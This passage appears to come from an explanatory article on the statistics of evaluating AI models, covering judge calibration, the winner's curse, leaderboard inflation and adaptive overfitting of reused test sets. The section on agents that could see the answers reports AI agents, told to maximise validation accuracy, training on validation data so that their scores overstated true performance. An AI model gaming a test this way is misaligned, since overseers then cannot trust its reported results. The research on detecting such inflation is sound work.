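Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, and the difference between the two values with its confidence interval. In biology, that interval ran from −0.46 to −0.13, which excludes zero and is a clear warning against a shared calibration. But an interval that includes zero doesn't mean a shared calibration is safe. In mathematics, the interval ran from −0.25 to +0.02, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead when the two models were almost exactly equal.

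A raw comparison can also be right by accident, when the grader's errors cancel out. On the law questions, Mistral Large's grades put Gemma 2.5 points ahead of Qwen, almost exactly the true gap of 2.6. But it passed 72% of Gemma's answers when only 33% were right, and it overrated Qwen by a similar amount.

These were small models, and the judges could not see the final answers, which probably made their task harder than usual, but the algebra is the same for any judge. A developer who relies on a judge needs human labels for a random sample of each version's answers, preferably to the same tasks, and new labels for every candidate. Checking that the judge treats two versions alike can take a lot of labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the judge passes 30% of B's wrong answers and 20% of A's, the developer would need about 290 wrong answers from each version, which means labelling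 more than 900 answers from each.

### When a judge saves labour

If every version needs its own labels, the judge is worth having only if it reduces their number. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that, under random sampling, no unbiased method can make the labels go further than a factor of

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

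even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. They also prove that if the judge agrees with the human verdicts no more often than the evaluated model is right, $\rho^2$ is at most one half. The judge can then do no better than double the value of each label.

A good model makes few mistakes, and a judge that makes as many can't reliably find them. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge grades 900 of the 1,000 correctly. The judge might catch 50 of the 100 wrong answers, miss the other 50, and mark 50 right answers wrong, so half of the answers it marks wrong are right. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.2 and $\tau$ is 1.25, so 100 labels with the judge's help are as useful as 125 without it.

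Measured savings were usually below the limit. On MMLU and MT-Bench, with pass-or-fail verdicts, the savings factor exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of plain verdicts improved the factor somewhat. The models are old now, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a developer uses.

The limit applies only if the judge is no better at its task than the evaluated model is at its own. A judge may do better because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it, and because a developer may have enough data to train a specialised grader. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model can at most quadruple the value of a label. The case for using a judge is therefore stronger when testing small, cheap models than when choosing between versions of the strongest one.

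Using model judges can be worthwhile even if it reduces the amount of human grading by less than half, because judges are much cheaper than people. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports spending $77.81 on judges' scores for a set of answers, and estimates that human grading would have cost between $5,000 and $7,500. Halving that human grading cost would save at least $2,500.

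In the example, using the judge makes each label as informative as at most 1.9 labels without it for A, and 1.6 for B. If the company did not pair the results, it would need about 8,400 labels for each version without the judge to have an 80% chance of detecting that A is 2 points better. With the judge, it would still need about 4,800 for each version.

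## Why does the best-scoring of many candidates tend to disappoint?

In the invented example, version B leads version A by 3 points on 500 tasks, and every calculation so far has treated B as the only candidate. Suppose instead that the engineer wrote ten versions, tested them all on the same 500 tasks and proposed the highest-scoring one. Because of the winner's curse, that version will probably score lower on new tasks, even if the grader makes no mistakes and the engineer is honest.

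### Choosing the maximum selects for luck

Let candidate $i$ have true performance $T_i$ and score $S_i = T_i + e_i$, where the random error $e_i$ averages zero. If the engineer picks a candidate before seeing any scores, its score will be right on average. But the winner is the candidate with the largest sum of $T_i$ and $e_i$, so it tends to have a favourable error as well as good true performance. If all the candidates are equally good, the winner is the one with the most favourable error.

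How lucky the winner is depends on the number of candidates, $N$. Suppose they are all equally good and their errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any positive number $t$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max e_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t \max e_i}\right] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t e_i}\right] = N e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first step holds because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The second holds because the largest term is one of the terms in the sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\max e_i] \le \ln N / t + t\sigma^2/2$, which is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$. Therefore

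$$\mathbb{E}[\max e_i] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}.$$

People often use this bound as an estimate. It correctly shows that the winner's luck grows very slowly with $N$, but it overstates how large that luck is, especially when $N$ is small. The table compares the bound with the exact average for independent errors. It also gives that average in points for candidates with a true performance of 60%, tested on 500 tasks, where $\sigma$ is 2.2 points.

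| Candidates | Winner's average luck, in units of $\sigma$ | $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ | In points, independent errors | In points, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 2.72 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

The last column is more realistic because all the candidates face the same tasks, so the errors they share cancel, as in any paired comparison. If the results of any two candidates have a correlation of $\rho$, only the errors they don't share affect which candidate wins, and $\sigma$ is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For A and B, $\rho$ was 0.57, so the factor is 0.66.

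With this overlap, the best of ten candidates that are no better than A will beat A by 2.2 points on average. It will lead by 3 points or more about a third of the time, compared with 8% for a single candidate. If B was the best of forty, the engineer should expect a lead of 3 points even when none of the forty is better than A.

*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that equal candidates are the worst case. Candidates are rarely all equal, and if one is truly better, it wins more often on merit, so luck plays a smaller part.

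The same effect appears wherever people choose between options by estimated value. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay based on work by the decision analysts Smith and Winkler, describes an executive who always picks the project with the highest estimated return. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen projects will on average return less than estimated.

### An inflated score or a worse choice

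The winner's curse can lead a developer to report an inflated score or to choose a candidate that is worse than another one available. The winning score is inflated in almost every choice among close candidates, because this requires only that luck had some influence on which one won. Choosing a much worse candidate is rarer, because luck has to outweigh a large difference in quality. On 500 tasks, a version that is 3 points worse than another will outscore it only about 7% of the time. A version that is 1 point worse will do so about 31% of the time, but choosing it lowers performance by only 1 point.

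Suppose the ten candidates' true performances vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The winner will then score about 2.7 points above the average candidate, of which 0.9 points are real and 1.8 are luck. The candidate that is truly best would on average be 1.5 points better than the average candidate, so the engineer must fairly often be choosing a different one. Choosing by score still beats choosing at random, but the gain is only a third of what the score suggests.

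*The Leaderboard Lottery* used data modelled on a public ranking of open models to measure how often the top-scoring model is truly the best. The top scorer was the best model between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task. At 95% confidence, the sets of models that could plausibly be the best contained between 8 and 35 models. Choosing the top scorer therefore commonly misses the best model, but when a test can't separate the models, the one chosen is often only slightly worse.

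The danger is greater when most candidates are worse than the incumbent. If an automated system proposes forty changes and each one lowers true performance by 1 point, the best-scoring change will still outscore the incumbent by about 2.1 points on average. A developer who promoted it would expect an improvement but would make the product worse.

Comparing two teams that searched to different extents can also lead to a wrong choice. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated two systems whose candidates all had the same true score of about 59.6%, on a test of 500 tasks. One system always reported the best of three candidates. The other reported the best of a larger number:

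| Candidates in the larger search | Average inflation of its score | How often it beat the best of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.5 points | 48% |
| 5 | +2.3 | 62% |
| 10 | +3.1 | 76% |
| 20 | +3.7 | 86% |
| 50 | +4.0 | 94% |

The last column reflects only how many candidates each side tried. When all the candidates are equally good, each is equally likely to come first, so the side that tried 50 of the 53 has a 94% chance of producing the winner.

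An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for this. In a related simulation with 50 equal candidates, the usual 95% interval around the winner's score contained its true performance only 49% of the time, and every miss was too high. The interval was wide enough for a candidate picked in advance, but its centre was 4.3 points too high.

### How large is the effect in real prompt searches?

People often write or generate many candidate prompts for one model and keep the one with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues studied this with eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, using two automatic prompt-search methods and four budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. For each combination, they scored the shortlist of prompts from the search on separate questions and compared the best score with a reference value. The best score averaged 1.85 points above the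 reference. The gap ranged from 1.0 points for one search method on law to 3.1 points for the other on mathematics.

Much of this gap is probably not due to luck. The reference value is the expected score of a rule that picks a prompt at random from the shortlist, slightly favoring prompts that score higher. A prompt that is 5 points more accurate than another is only about 5% more likely to be picked, so the reference is close to the shortlist's average score. The best prompt should beat that average even without luck.

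Zhang and colleagues also compared the best score with what choosing the top prompt would achieve on redrawn sets of questions, and the average excess fell to 0.22 points. This is probably too low, because they drew the new sets from the original questions and valued each prompt by its original score, which includes any luck. The true inflation probably lies between this figure and the earlier one.

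*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measured the effect on three simpler tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is subjective. The researchers had two small models answer the questions using 105 to 111 prompts per task and recorded which answers were correct. They could then simulate any search by drawing some of the prompts and questions from these records, picking the best-scoring prompt and checking it on the remaining questions. The largest inflation they report is 8.8 points, for the best of 100 prompts on 100 questions. The simulations also reproduced the inflation found in a real evolutionary prompt search on all three tasks.

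The prompts in these searches were so similar that together they behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent candidates. This effective number affects how much to correct the winner's score when subtracting $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. On 100 questions, $\sigma$ is at most 5 points, so the formula would subtract up to 15.2 points for 100 candidates and up to 7.9 for 3.5. In the study, a correction based on the full number of prompts overshot so far that it was worse than no correction. When the correction used the effective number, no other method tested had a lower mean squared error.

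Prompts written by a language model were the least varied. Their ratio of effective to actual candidates was between 0.017 and 0.041, compared with 0.14 to 0.24 for prompts written by people or paraphrased from existing ones. The researchers had expected the opposite. If a developer asks a model for a hundred prompts, luck therefore raises the winner's score less than it would with a hundred independent prompts, but the developer probably also explores fewer real alternatives.

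A developer with a fixed budget must divide it between testing more prompts and using more questions per prompt. In the study, spending almost the whole budget on questions worked best on tasks where accuracy was already near its ceiling. On a task with room for improvement, testing more prompts continued to help.

### Records on public leaderboards

Public rankings choose the best of many systems by design. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much this inflates the top scores on 14 benchmarks by repeating the selection on random samples of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, with repeats allowed, and found the system that scored highest on them. They then subtracted that system's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the 268. The average difference over 5,000 such samples estimates how much luck adds to the leader's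 score on 268 tasks, and multiplying it by $\sqrt{268/500}$ adjusts it to the full test.

The two systems that tied for first on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 each scored 79.2%, and the method gives an estimated inflation of 0.9 points. This is small for a ranking of 173 systems because most of them were too weak to compete for first place. Across all 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest were for tests with only 50 tasks.

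The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of these rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a new record should exceed the old one by more than the estimated inflation. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't properly test whether the new leader is better. The old record was also the best of many, so its inflation partly cancels that of the new one. A paired comparison of the two systems would be more informative.

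To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, ranked the systems on one half and scored the leader again on the other. They did this 200 times per benchmark. The leader's average scores on the two halves differed by 2.38 points before the correction and by 0.73 after it. The inflation on a full benchmark would be smaller than 2.38 points, because scores based on more tasks are less noisy.

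### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In the best-known public case, outsiders could not see how many candidates were tested. Chatbot Arena let some companies test unreleased models under anonymous names and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified such models by sampling the site's comparisons between January and March 2025. They found 27 from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the Arena's separate ranking for image tasks. They found ten from Google on the main ranking and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and their own experience of submitting models prompted the study.

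Singh and colleagues simulated a company whose variants had an average score of 1200. Their paper gives inconsistent figures for the result. In the text, testing 20 variants gains about 50 points, but in a summary box, testing ten gains about 100. On the Elo scale, a 50-point lead corresponds to winning 57% of votes, and a 100-point lead to 64%.

Some of the simulated gain is real, because the variants differed in true quality and testing helped the company find a good one. The published score is misleading only by the part of the gain that comes from luck in the votes. The Arena's operators disputed the paper's findings.

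Singh and colleagues tested how much luck affects scores on the live site by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the operators that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, but that gap may partly reflect a real difference in quality.

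The margins of error for the identical copies also allow a rough estimate of what luck could add in a larger search. They imply a standard error of about 11 points. If a company tested 27 identical copies with that precision, the best would score about 22 points too high on average. Meta's actual gain is unknown because Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of its private variants.

The effect on the public ranking also depends on which votes count. If a published score includes only votes cast after the company has chosen its model, the luck in the earlier votes doesn't affect it. If the earlier votes are included too, their luck inflates the score less as new votes arrive. When nine-tenths of the votes are new, a tenth of the original inflation remains.

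Singh and colleagues recommended that the Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test, for example to three at a time. When three variants are equally good, the highest score exceeds their true level by only 0.85 standard errors on average, compared with 2.0 for 27 variants. But a company could still test many variants in succession. Publishing all the scores would be more effective, because readers could see how many variants were tested and how close the winner was to the rest.

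### Scoring the winner again

The simplest remedy is to test the winner on fresh tasks. Its luck on the old tasks does not affect its results on the new ones, so its new score is right on average, however many candidates it beat. Averaging the two scores would keep half of the inflation, so it is better to discard the old one.

The second test adds few attempts, because only the winner and the incumbent need to be tested. Testing forty candidates on 500 tasks takes 20,000 attempts, and testing A and B on 500 new ones takes only another 1,000. Most of the extra work is writing the new tasks. A company that can't produce them can set aside 250 of its existing tasks before the search begins, choose the winner on the other 250, and then score it on those set aside. The second score is then unbiased, but the choice is noisier, and the standard error of the difference between A and B rises from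 2.0 points to 2.8 with only 250 tasks.

Running the winner again on the same tasks removes only part of its luck, because the selected tasks may happen to favor it. Under the earlier assumptions about A and B, variation between attempts accounts for about 60% of the variance of the difference in their scores, so new runs of both versions would remove about 60% of B's expected luck.

Fresh tasks also become less reliable with reuse. If B does badly on them and the engineer tries the runner-up, then the next in line, the engineer is again choosing the best of several on one test. The tasks become even less reliable if the engineer designs new candidates based on the results.

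### Shrinking the estimate

A developer without fresh tasks can adjust the measured lead for what is known about typical changes. Suppose that past changes to the programming assistant had true effects averaging zero, with a standard deviation of $\tau$. This is the prior, a description of what the developer should expect before testing a new candidate. If the test then gives a lead of $x$ with a standard error of $s$, and both distributions are normal, the expected true lead is

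$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,x.$$

The fraction is always less than one, so the estimate shrinks towards zero. For B, $x$ is 3 points and $s$ is 2. If $\tau$ is 1 point, the fraction is $1/(1+4) = 0.2$ and the expected true lead is only 0.6 points. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tau^2 s^2/(\tau^2+s^2)} = 0.89$ points. The expected lead is therefore $0.6/0.89 = 0.67$ standard deviations above zero, which under a normal distribution gives B a 75% chance of being better.

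In the earlier calculation, the chance was about 93%, because it gave no special weight to small effects. The answer depends heavily on the prior:

| Typical size of a true effect ($\tau$) | Expected true lead | Chance that B is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 64% |
| 1 point | 0.6 | 75% |
| 2 points | 1.5 | 86% |
| 5 points | 2.6 | 92% |

Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse* objected that it is often unclear which prior to use. A team that tests many versions can estimate one from its own results, because the variance of the candidates' scores is the variance of their true performance plus the variance of their errors. If forty candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 1.75 points, and their errors on the shared tasks have one of 1.44, the true differences have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.75^2 - 1.44^2} \approx 1$ point. The result also depends on the prior's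 average. If a typical change makes the assistant half a point worse, B's expected lead falls from 0.6 points to 0.2, and the chance that B is better falls to 59%.

Shrinkage usually lowers the estimates without changing which candidate is chosen. If the developer gives every candidate the same test and expects the same of each beforehand, all the leads shrink by the same fraction and the order stays the same.

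When some scores are noisier than others, the version with the largest measured lead may not have the largest expected true lead. Suppose a third version, C, leads A by 5 points on a quick test of 50 tasks. The standard error of that lead is 6.3 points, so with a $\tau$ of 1 point, C's expected true lead is only 0.1 points. B is the better choice despite its smaller measured lead, because it was tested on 500 tasks.

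## Does reusing one test set for many versions make it misleading?

In the last section, the engineer wrote all the candidates before seeing any scores. In real development, an engineer usually tests one version, uses the result to design the next, and tests that one on the same tasks. After enough rounds, the versions may come to suit the quirks of those tasks without getting any better at the work itself. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it can raise a score much more than picking the luckiest version from a batch.

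### How a version comes to depend on its test

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* that picking the best of several candidates and testing round after round would both cause false promotions even if every round used fresh tasks. Standard corrections for the number of tests address those errors, but not the errors that come from adapting candidates to earlier results on the same tasks.

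To see why, take $k$ versions that the engineer fixed in advance and tested on $n$ tasks. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its true value. Adding up the risk for all $k$ versions, the chance that any score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With 500 tasks and 95% confidence, one version's score is within 6.1 points of its true performance. For forty versions, all the scores are within 8.6 points, and for a thousand, within 10.3. Testing many fixed versions therefore reduces accuracy only slightly.

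The inequality applies only if the version is independent of the tasks, and a version built from earlier scores on those tasks isn't. A different 500 tasks would have produced different scores, and the engineer would have built something else, so the same tasks affect both which version exists and what score it gets. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, gives the example of a company that tests improvements on an internal benchmark before deploying them. If the company keeps using the benchmark to choose models and settings, it may eventually become unreliable.

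### A high score made of guesses

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how far feedback alone can raise a score. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions and reports only the total score. A contestant who cannot read the questions submits many lists of random answers and keeps those that score above 50%. The contestant then answers each question the way most of the kept lists did.

A typical kept list scores about 51.8%, so each of its answers is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Voting adds up these slight advantages. After $k$ lists, the expected score is roughly

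$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote of the kept lists | Either one on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 54.8% | 56% | 50% |
| 100 | 55.6% | 60% | 50% |
| 500 | 56.8% | 71% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 57.2% | 79% | 50% |

The best single list gains only from the winner's curse, but the majority vote's score rises with the square root of the number of lists until it nears 100%. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 4,000 questions for the public score and 8,000 others. The public score climbed steadily while accuracy on the other questions stayed near 50%. Rounding the reported scores doesn't prevent this unless the rounding is very coarse.

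An engineer who tries a hundred small changes to a programming assistant's prompt, keeps every one that raised the score and merges them is following the same steps as the guessing procedure. Even if none of the changes helps in general, the merged version may score higher on these tasks. The gain would probably be smaller than in the table, because changes to a prompt interfere with each other in ways that votes don't.

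### Telling the designer less

The formal study of this problem began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). A year later, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout. The developer has one set of tasks to study freely and a second, hidden set. A program called Thresholdout scores each new version on both sets and compares the results:

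1. If the two scores roughly agree, it reports the score on the open set, so the developer learns only that the hidden set gave no warning.
2. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the hidden score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
3. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so replacing any one hidden task would barely change the probabilities of the program's answers. Researchers first developed this property, called differential privacy, to protect people whose records are in a database. A developer who learns almost nothing about any single task cannot fit a version to it. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of versions the program can check grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of overfitted versions grows no faster than the square of that size.

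The proof is more useful for understanding how the risk grows than for choosing a test size. If its constants are taken literally, a test would need about 14 million hidden tasks to check forty versions to within 3 points at 95% confidence, with a budget of one warning. Writing a fresh test for each version would take only about 160,000 tasks in total.

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, reveals less by reporting a new version's score only if it beats the best score so far by more than a set margin. It rounds that score to a multiple of the margin. If the version doesn't clear the margin, the Ladder repeats the old best score, and the developer doesn't learn whether the version came close or failed badly.

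This defeats the guessing method because random lists rarely set records. Among 1,000 random lists, only seven or eight on average would beat all the earlier ones, even if no margin were required, so the contestant gets that many useful lists instead of 500. Blum and Hardt prove that, however the $k$ versions are chosen, the record stays accurate to within a multiple of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of tasks, while the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) improved the dependence on $n$ from $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-0.4}$ by adding randomness.

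A practical form of the Ladder sets the margin at one standard error of the paired difference. In the invented example that is 2.0 points, so version B's 3-point lead over A would count as a new record. This is a weak test of whether B is better, because a version exactly as good as A would pass it about 16% of the time. The margin is meant to limit what the designer learns. It also seems to have little effect on rankings in normal use. Blum and Hardt reran a contest from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original.

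The guarantee weakens if one person can collect several streams of feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the number of test examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. The same should apply if ten agents, each with its own record, search in parallel and pool what they learn.

### Why few bits permit little overfitting

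Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument, which covers the Ladder too. Suppose that everything the designer learns from the test fits into $b$ bits, each a yes or a no. There are then at most $2^b$ different messages the designer could receive. For each message, the designer would build one particular version, and anyone who knew the designer's habits could write down all $2^b$ versions before seeing the test. Each of those versions is independent of the tasks, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. Adding up the risks gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an error of no more than

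$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A designer who receives $b$ bits can exploit the test no better than someone who prepares $2^b$ versions in advance and picks the luckiest. A very lucky score on a large test is so improbable that even a great many versions don't help much. Ten bits correspond to about a thousand versions, and on 500 tasks they raise the limit only from 6.1 points to 10.3.

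The table gives this limit, in points at 95% confidence, for a version chosen after forty tests.

| What the designer learns | Bits | 500 tasks | 5,000 tasks | 50,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Which versions set a record, stopping at the fifth | 16 | 12.2 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Any yes or no about each version | 40 | 17.7 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| The exact score of each version | 359 to 624 | 50 | 19 | 6.6 |

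Answers about whether a score is a new record take fewer bits than other yes-or-no answers because most of them are "no", and a short list of the exceptions describes them all. One-bit answers can still make a test set misleading. The guessing method uses only whether each list scored above 50%, and it reaches 79% after a thousand lists.

These are ceilings for the worst possible designer. Forty random lists raise the score on 500 questions by about 6 points, well below the ceiling of 17.7 for forty bits, and a designer who isn't trying to exploit the test should gain less. Finding out how much less requires experiments.

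### ImageNet and Kaggle

By the late 2010s, researchers had been choosing image classifiers on the same few test sets for years. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new images for CIFAR-10, one of these sets, following the original procedure as closely as they could. A broad range of models lost 4% to 10% in accuracy on the new images. The same group then rebuilt the ImageNet test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) and again found large drops.

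The newest models had the smallest drops. If adaptive overfitting had been the cause, they should have had the largest, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. The models ranked in almost the same order on both tests, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one. The optimism gap, which is the improvement on the reused test minus the improvement on a held-out set, was therefore negative. Recht and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 drops to small differences between the old and new images.

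In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues looked for the same problem in more than a hundred Kaggle contests. Contestants could see a public ranking while they worked, but Kaggle decided the final ranking on separate data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports that the study found little sign of substantial overfitting. However, Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit, and contestants know that fitting the data behind the public ranking won't win the prize. A company's internal test may have neither safeguard.

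Researchers have proposed several reasons why reusing a test set is much less misleading in practice than in the worst case. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are in effect using the Ladder. Bertran and colleagues list other reasons, including that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so there are fewer distinct candidates than there appear to be. Another is that guessing works poorly when a question has a thousand possible answers, as on ImageNet, instead of two.

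### Strategies in 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues' own explanation is that successful strategies are short. A researcher may see hundreds of scores but often ends up using only a brief list of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a learning rate. If another expert could rebuild the model from that list, the model can't contain much information about the test. It is hard to check whether the list is enough with people, because they can't forget what they have seen, but an AI agent can start again with an empty memory.

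The experiment used eight datasets, including census records, ImageNet and text for training a language model. On each one, an agent running Claude Opus repeatedly edited the training code, trained a model and received the model's score on a validation set, the data used for comparing candidates. Each time the agent reached a new best score, a second agent condensed the strategy into at most 32 tokens. A third agent then trained a model from scratch using those tokens and the training data, without access to the validation set or the first agent's code or notes.

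The third agent came within 5% of the first agent's score, or beat it, on 38 of these 41 checkpoints. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The tokens did contribute, because on the six datasets where the researchers tried an empty prompt, the third agent only roughly matched the first agent's earliest result. In one language-modelling run, the strategy departed from the default settings in about 30 ways. Performance held up when the researchers cut the prompt to 16 tokens but fell sharply at 8.

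In a second experiment, the first agent learned only whether each model had beaten its best so far. On all eight datasets, it did as well as it had with full scores, or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues had limited the agent to 50 tests and seven records in advance, so the counting argument applies. For a validation set of 5,000 examples, it gives a margin of 2.4 points for the first record and 4.7 for the seventh. A sharper inequality for pass-or-fail results reduced the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification datasets. Validation and held-out scores on those datasets differed by at most 1.9 points.

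The one-bit experiment gives the stronger guarantee. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, 32 tokens can carry about 530 bits, which is more information than forty exact scores on a 5,000-task test. The formula then allows an error of 19 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, since the agents use only a small fraction of the possible messages. The 5% tolerance is also wide for choosing between close versions. At an accuracy of 94%, it is 4.7 points, so a false lead as large as B's could go undetected.

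### Agents that could see the answers

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They told the agents to maximise validation accuracy and nothing else, and let them read the validation examples and answers. They also shrank the validation set on five of the eight datasets, in one case from 5,000 images to 200, and on two they added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result.

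The agents overfitted by training on the validation data, which is closer to test tasks leaking into training than to the slow effect of repeated scoring. The researchers changed several conditions at once, so the experiment can't show how much the aggressive instructions mattered. An agent that had the same instructions but could see only its score might have overfitted much less.

When a fresh agent tried to reproduce each checkpoint from a 128-token description, it fell more than 5% short on all 38 overfitted checkpoints and on 6 of the other 64. A developer who suspects that an automated search has exploited the test could use this as a check, though it requires another training run. The check would catch false gains as large as these, but the experiment provides no evidence that it would catch a false gain of 2 or 3 points.

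### Tuning an agent's scaffold

Agent benchmarks are much smaller than the datasets in these experiments. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a method that automatically rewrites an agent's scaffold based on its results. The study used three models and the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. When the method received the results of the tasks' own tests as feedback, it raised the average score from 67.6% to 69.7% on the same tasks that had guided the rewriting. The average rose to 82.0% when the original agent instead had five attempts at each task and the tests were used to pick one that passed. Wang and colleagues conclude that much of the gain reported for such methods comes from the extra attempts.

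They then used 45 tasks for rewriting, 10 for choosing the best scaffold and 34 held-out tasks for the final test. The average score on the final test was 63.2% both before and after rewriting. One model gained 1.2 points, one stayed the same and one lost 1.4. Wang and colleagues describe this as severe overfitting, but the evidence for that is weak. If these agents vary as much as A and B, two runs on 34 tasks give a standard error of about 6 points for each model, so the test could easily have missed a real gain of 2 points. There was also little gain to lose, because the rewritten scaffolds had improved by only 2.1 points on the full set of tasks used to tune them. Whether or not overfitting is the cause, the result is a good reason to doubt that the method helps on Terminal-Bench.

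Fitting the test is also sometimes the goal. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, Wang and colleagues let agents rewrite their scaffold separately for each game. Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. The agent gets feedback from the same game it has to play, so adapting to that game is a real improvement, though it doesn't mean the same scaffold would do as well on other games.

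Another way to avoid adaptive overfitting is to leave the scores out of the search. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, had an agent propose changes to its own code, inspect them and combine the compatible ones. The only test was whether the program still ran. The agent's score on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. Since no benchmark results entered the search, feedback from scores cannot explain this gain of 25.6 points. Two methods that used scores to guide the search reached 86.7% and 88.3%, but these further gains amount to fewer than two tasks out of 60, which is well within chance.

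### Which tests survive reuse

The reassuring evidence comes mostly from tests with thousands of examples, on which people or agents tried familiar methods and saw little more than a total score. A company with a 500-task test can reuse it fewer times before the scores become misleading, and automation reaches that point sooner. The loop described earlier, which ran 700 experiments in two days, could score more versions on a test in a week than a small team would in a year.

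The kind of feedback may matter most. An engineer who spends a month reading A's failures learns far more than the number of scores they see would suggest, and no useful bound applies. But engineers also find real faults by reading failures, so forbidding it would slow down progress. The company can let the engineer read one set of tasks and keep another set that returns only a yes or no. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, the agents performed just as well under that restriction.

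A company can also measure directly how much reuse has inflated its results. Suppose B leads A by 3 points on the reused tasks and by 1 point on 500 new ones, an optimism gap of 2 points. Each lead has a standard error of 2.0 points, which gives the gap a standard error of 2.8 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap this large. Comparing the current version with one from a year earlier is a better check, because any overfitting has had a year to build up, while the standard error of the gap can rise only to about 4.4 points. If the measured improvement over that year is 25 points on the old tasks and 10 on the new ones, chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap, and the company should replace the old tasks.

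## When does a rising score stop meaning a better model?

If the company could run both versions on an endless supply of new programming tasks, chance would disappear from the comparison, along with the winner's curse and adaptive overfitting. But any systematic error that affects the two versions differently would remain. That error can also grow during development, because a developer who keeps promoting the higher-scoring version selects for whatever raises the score, including errors in the test.

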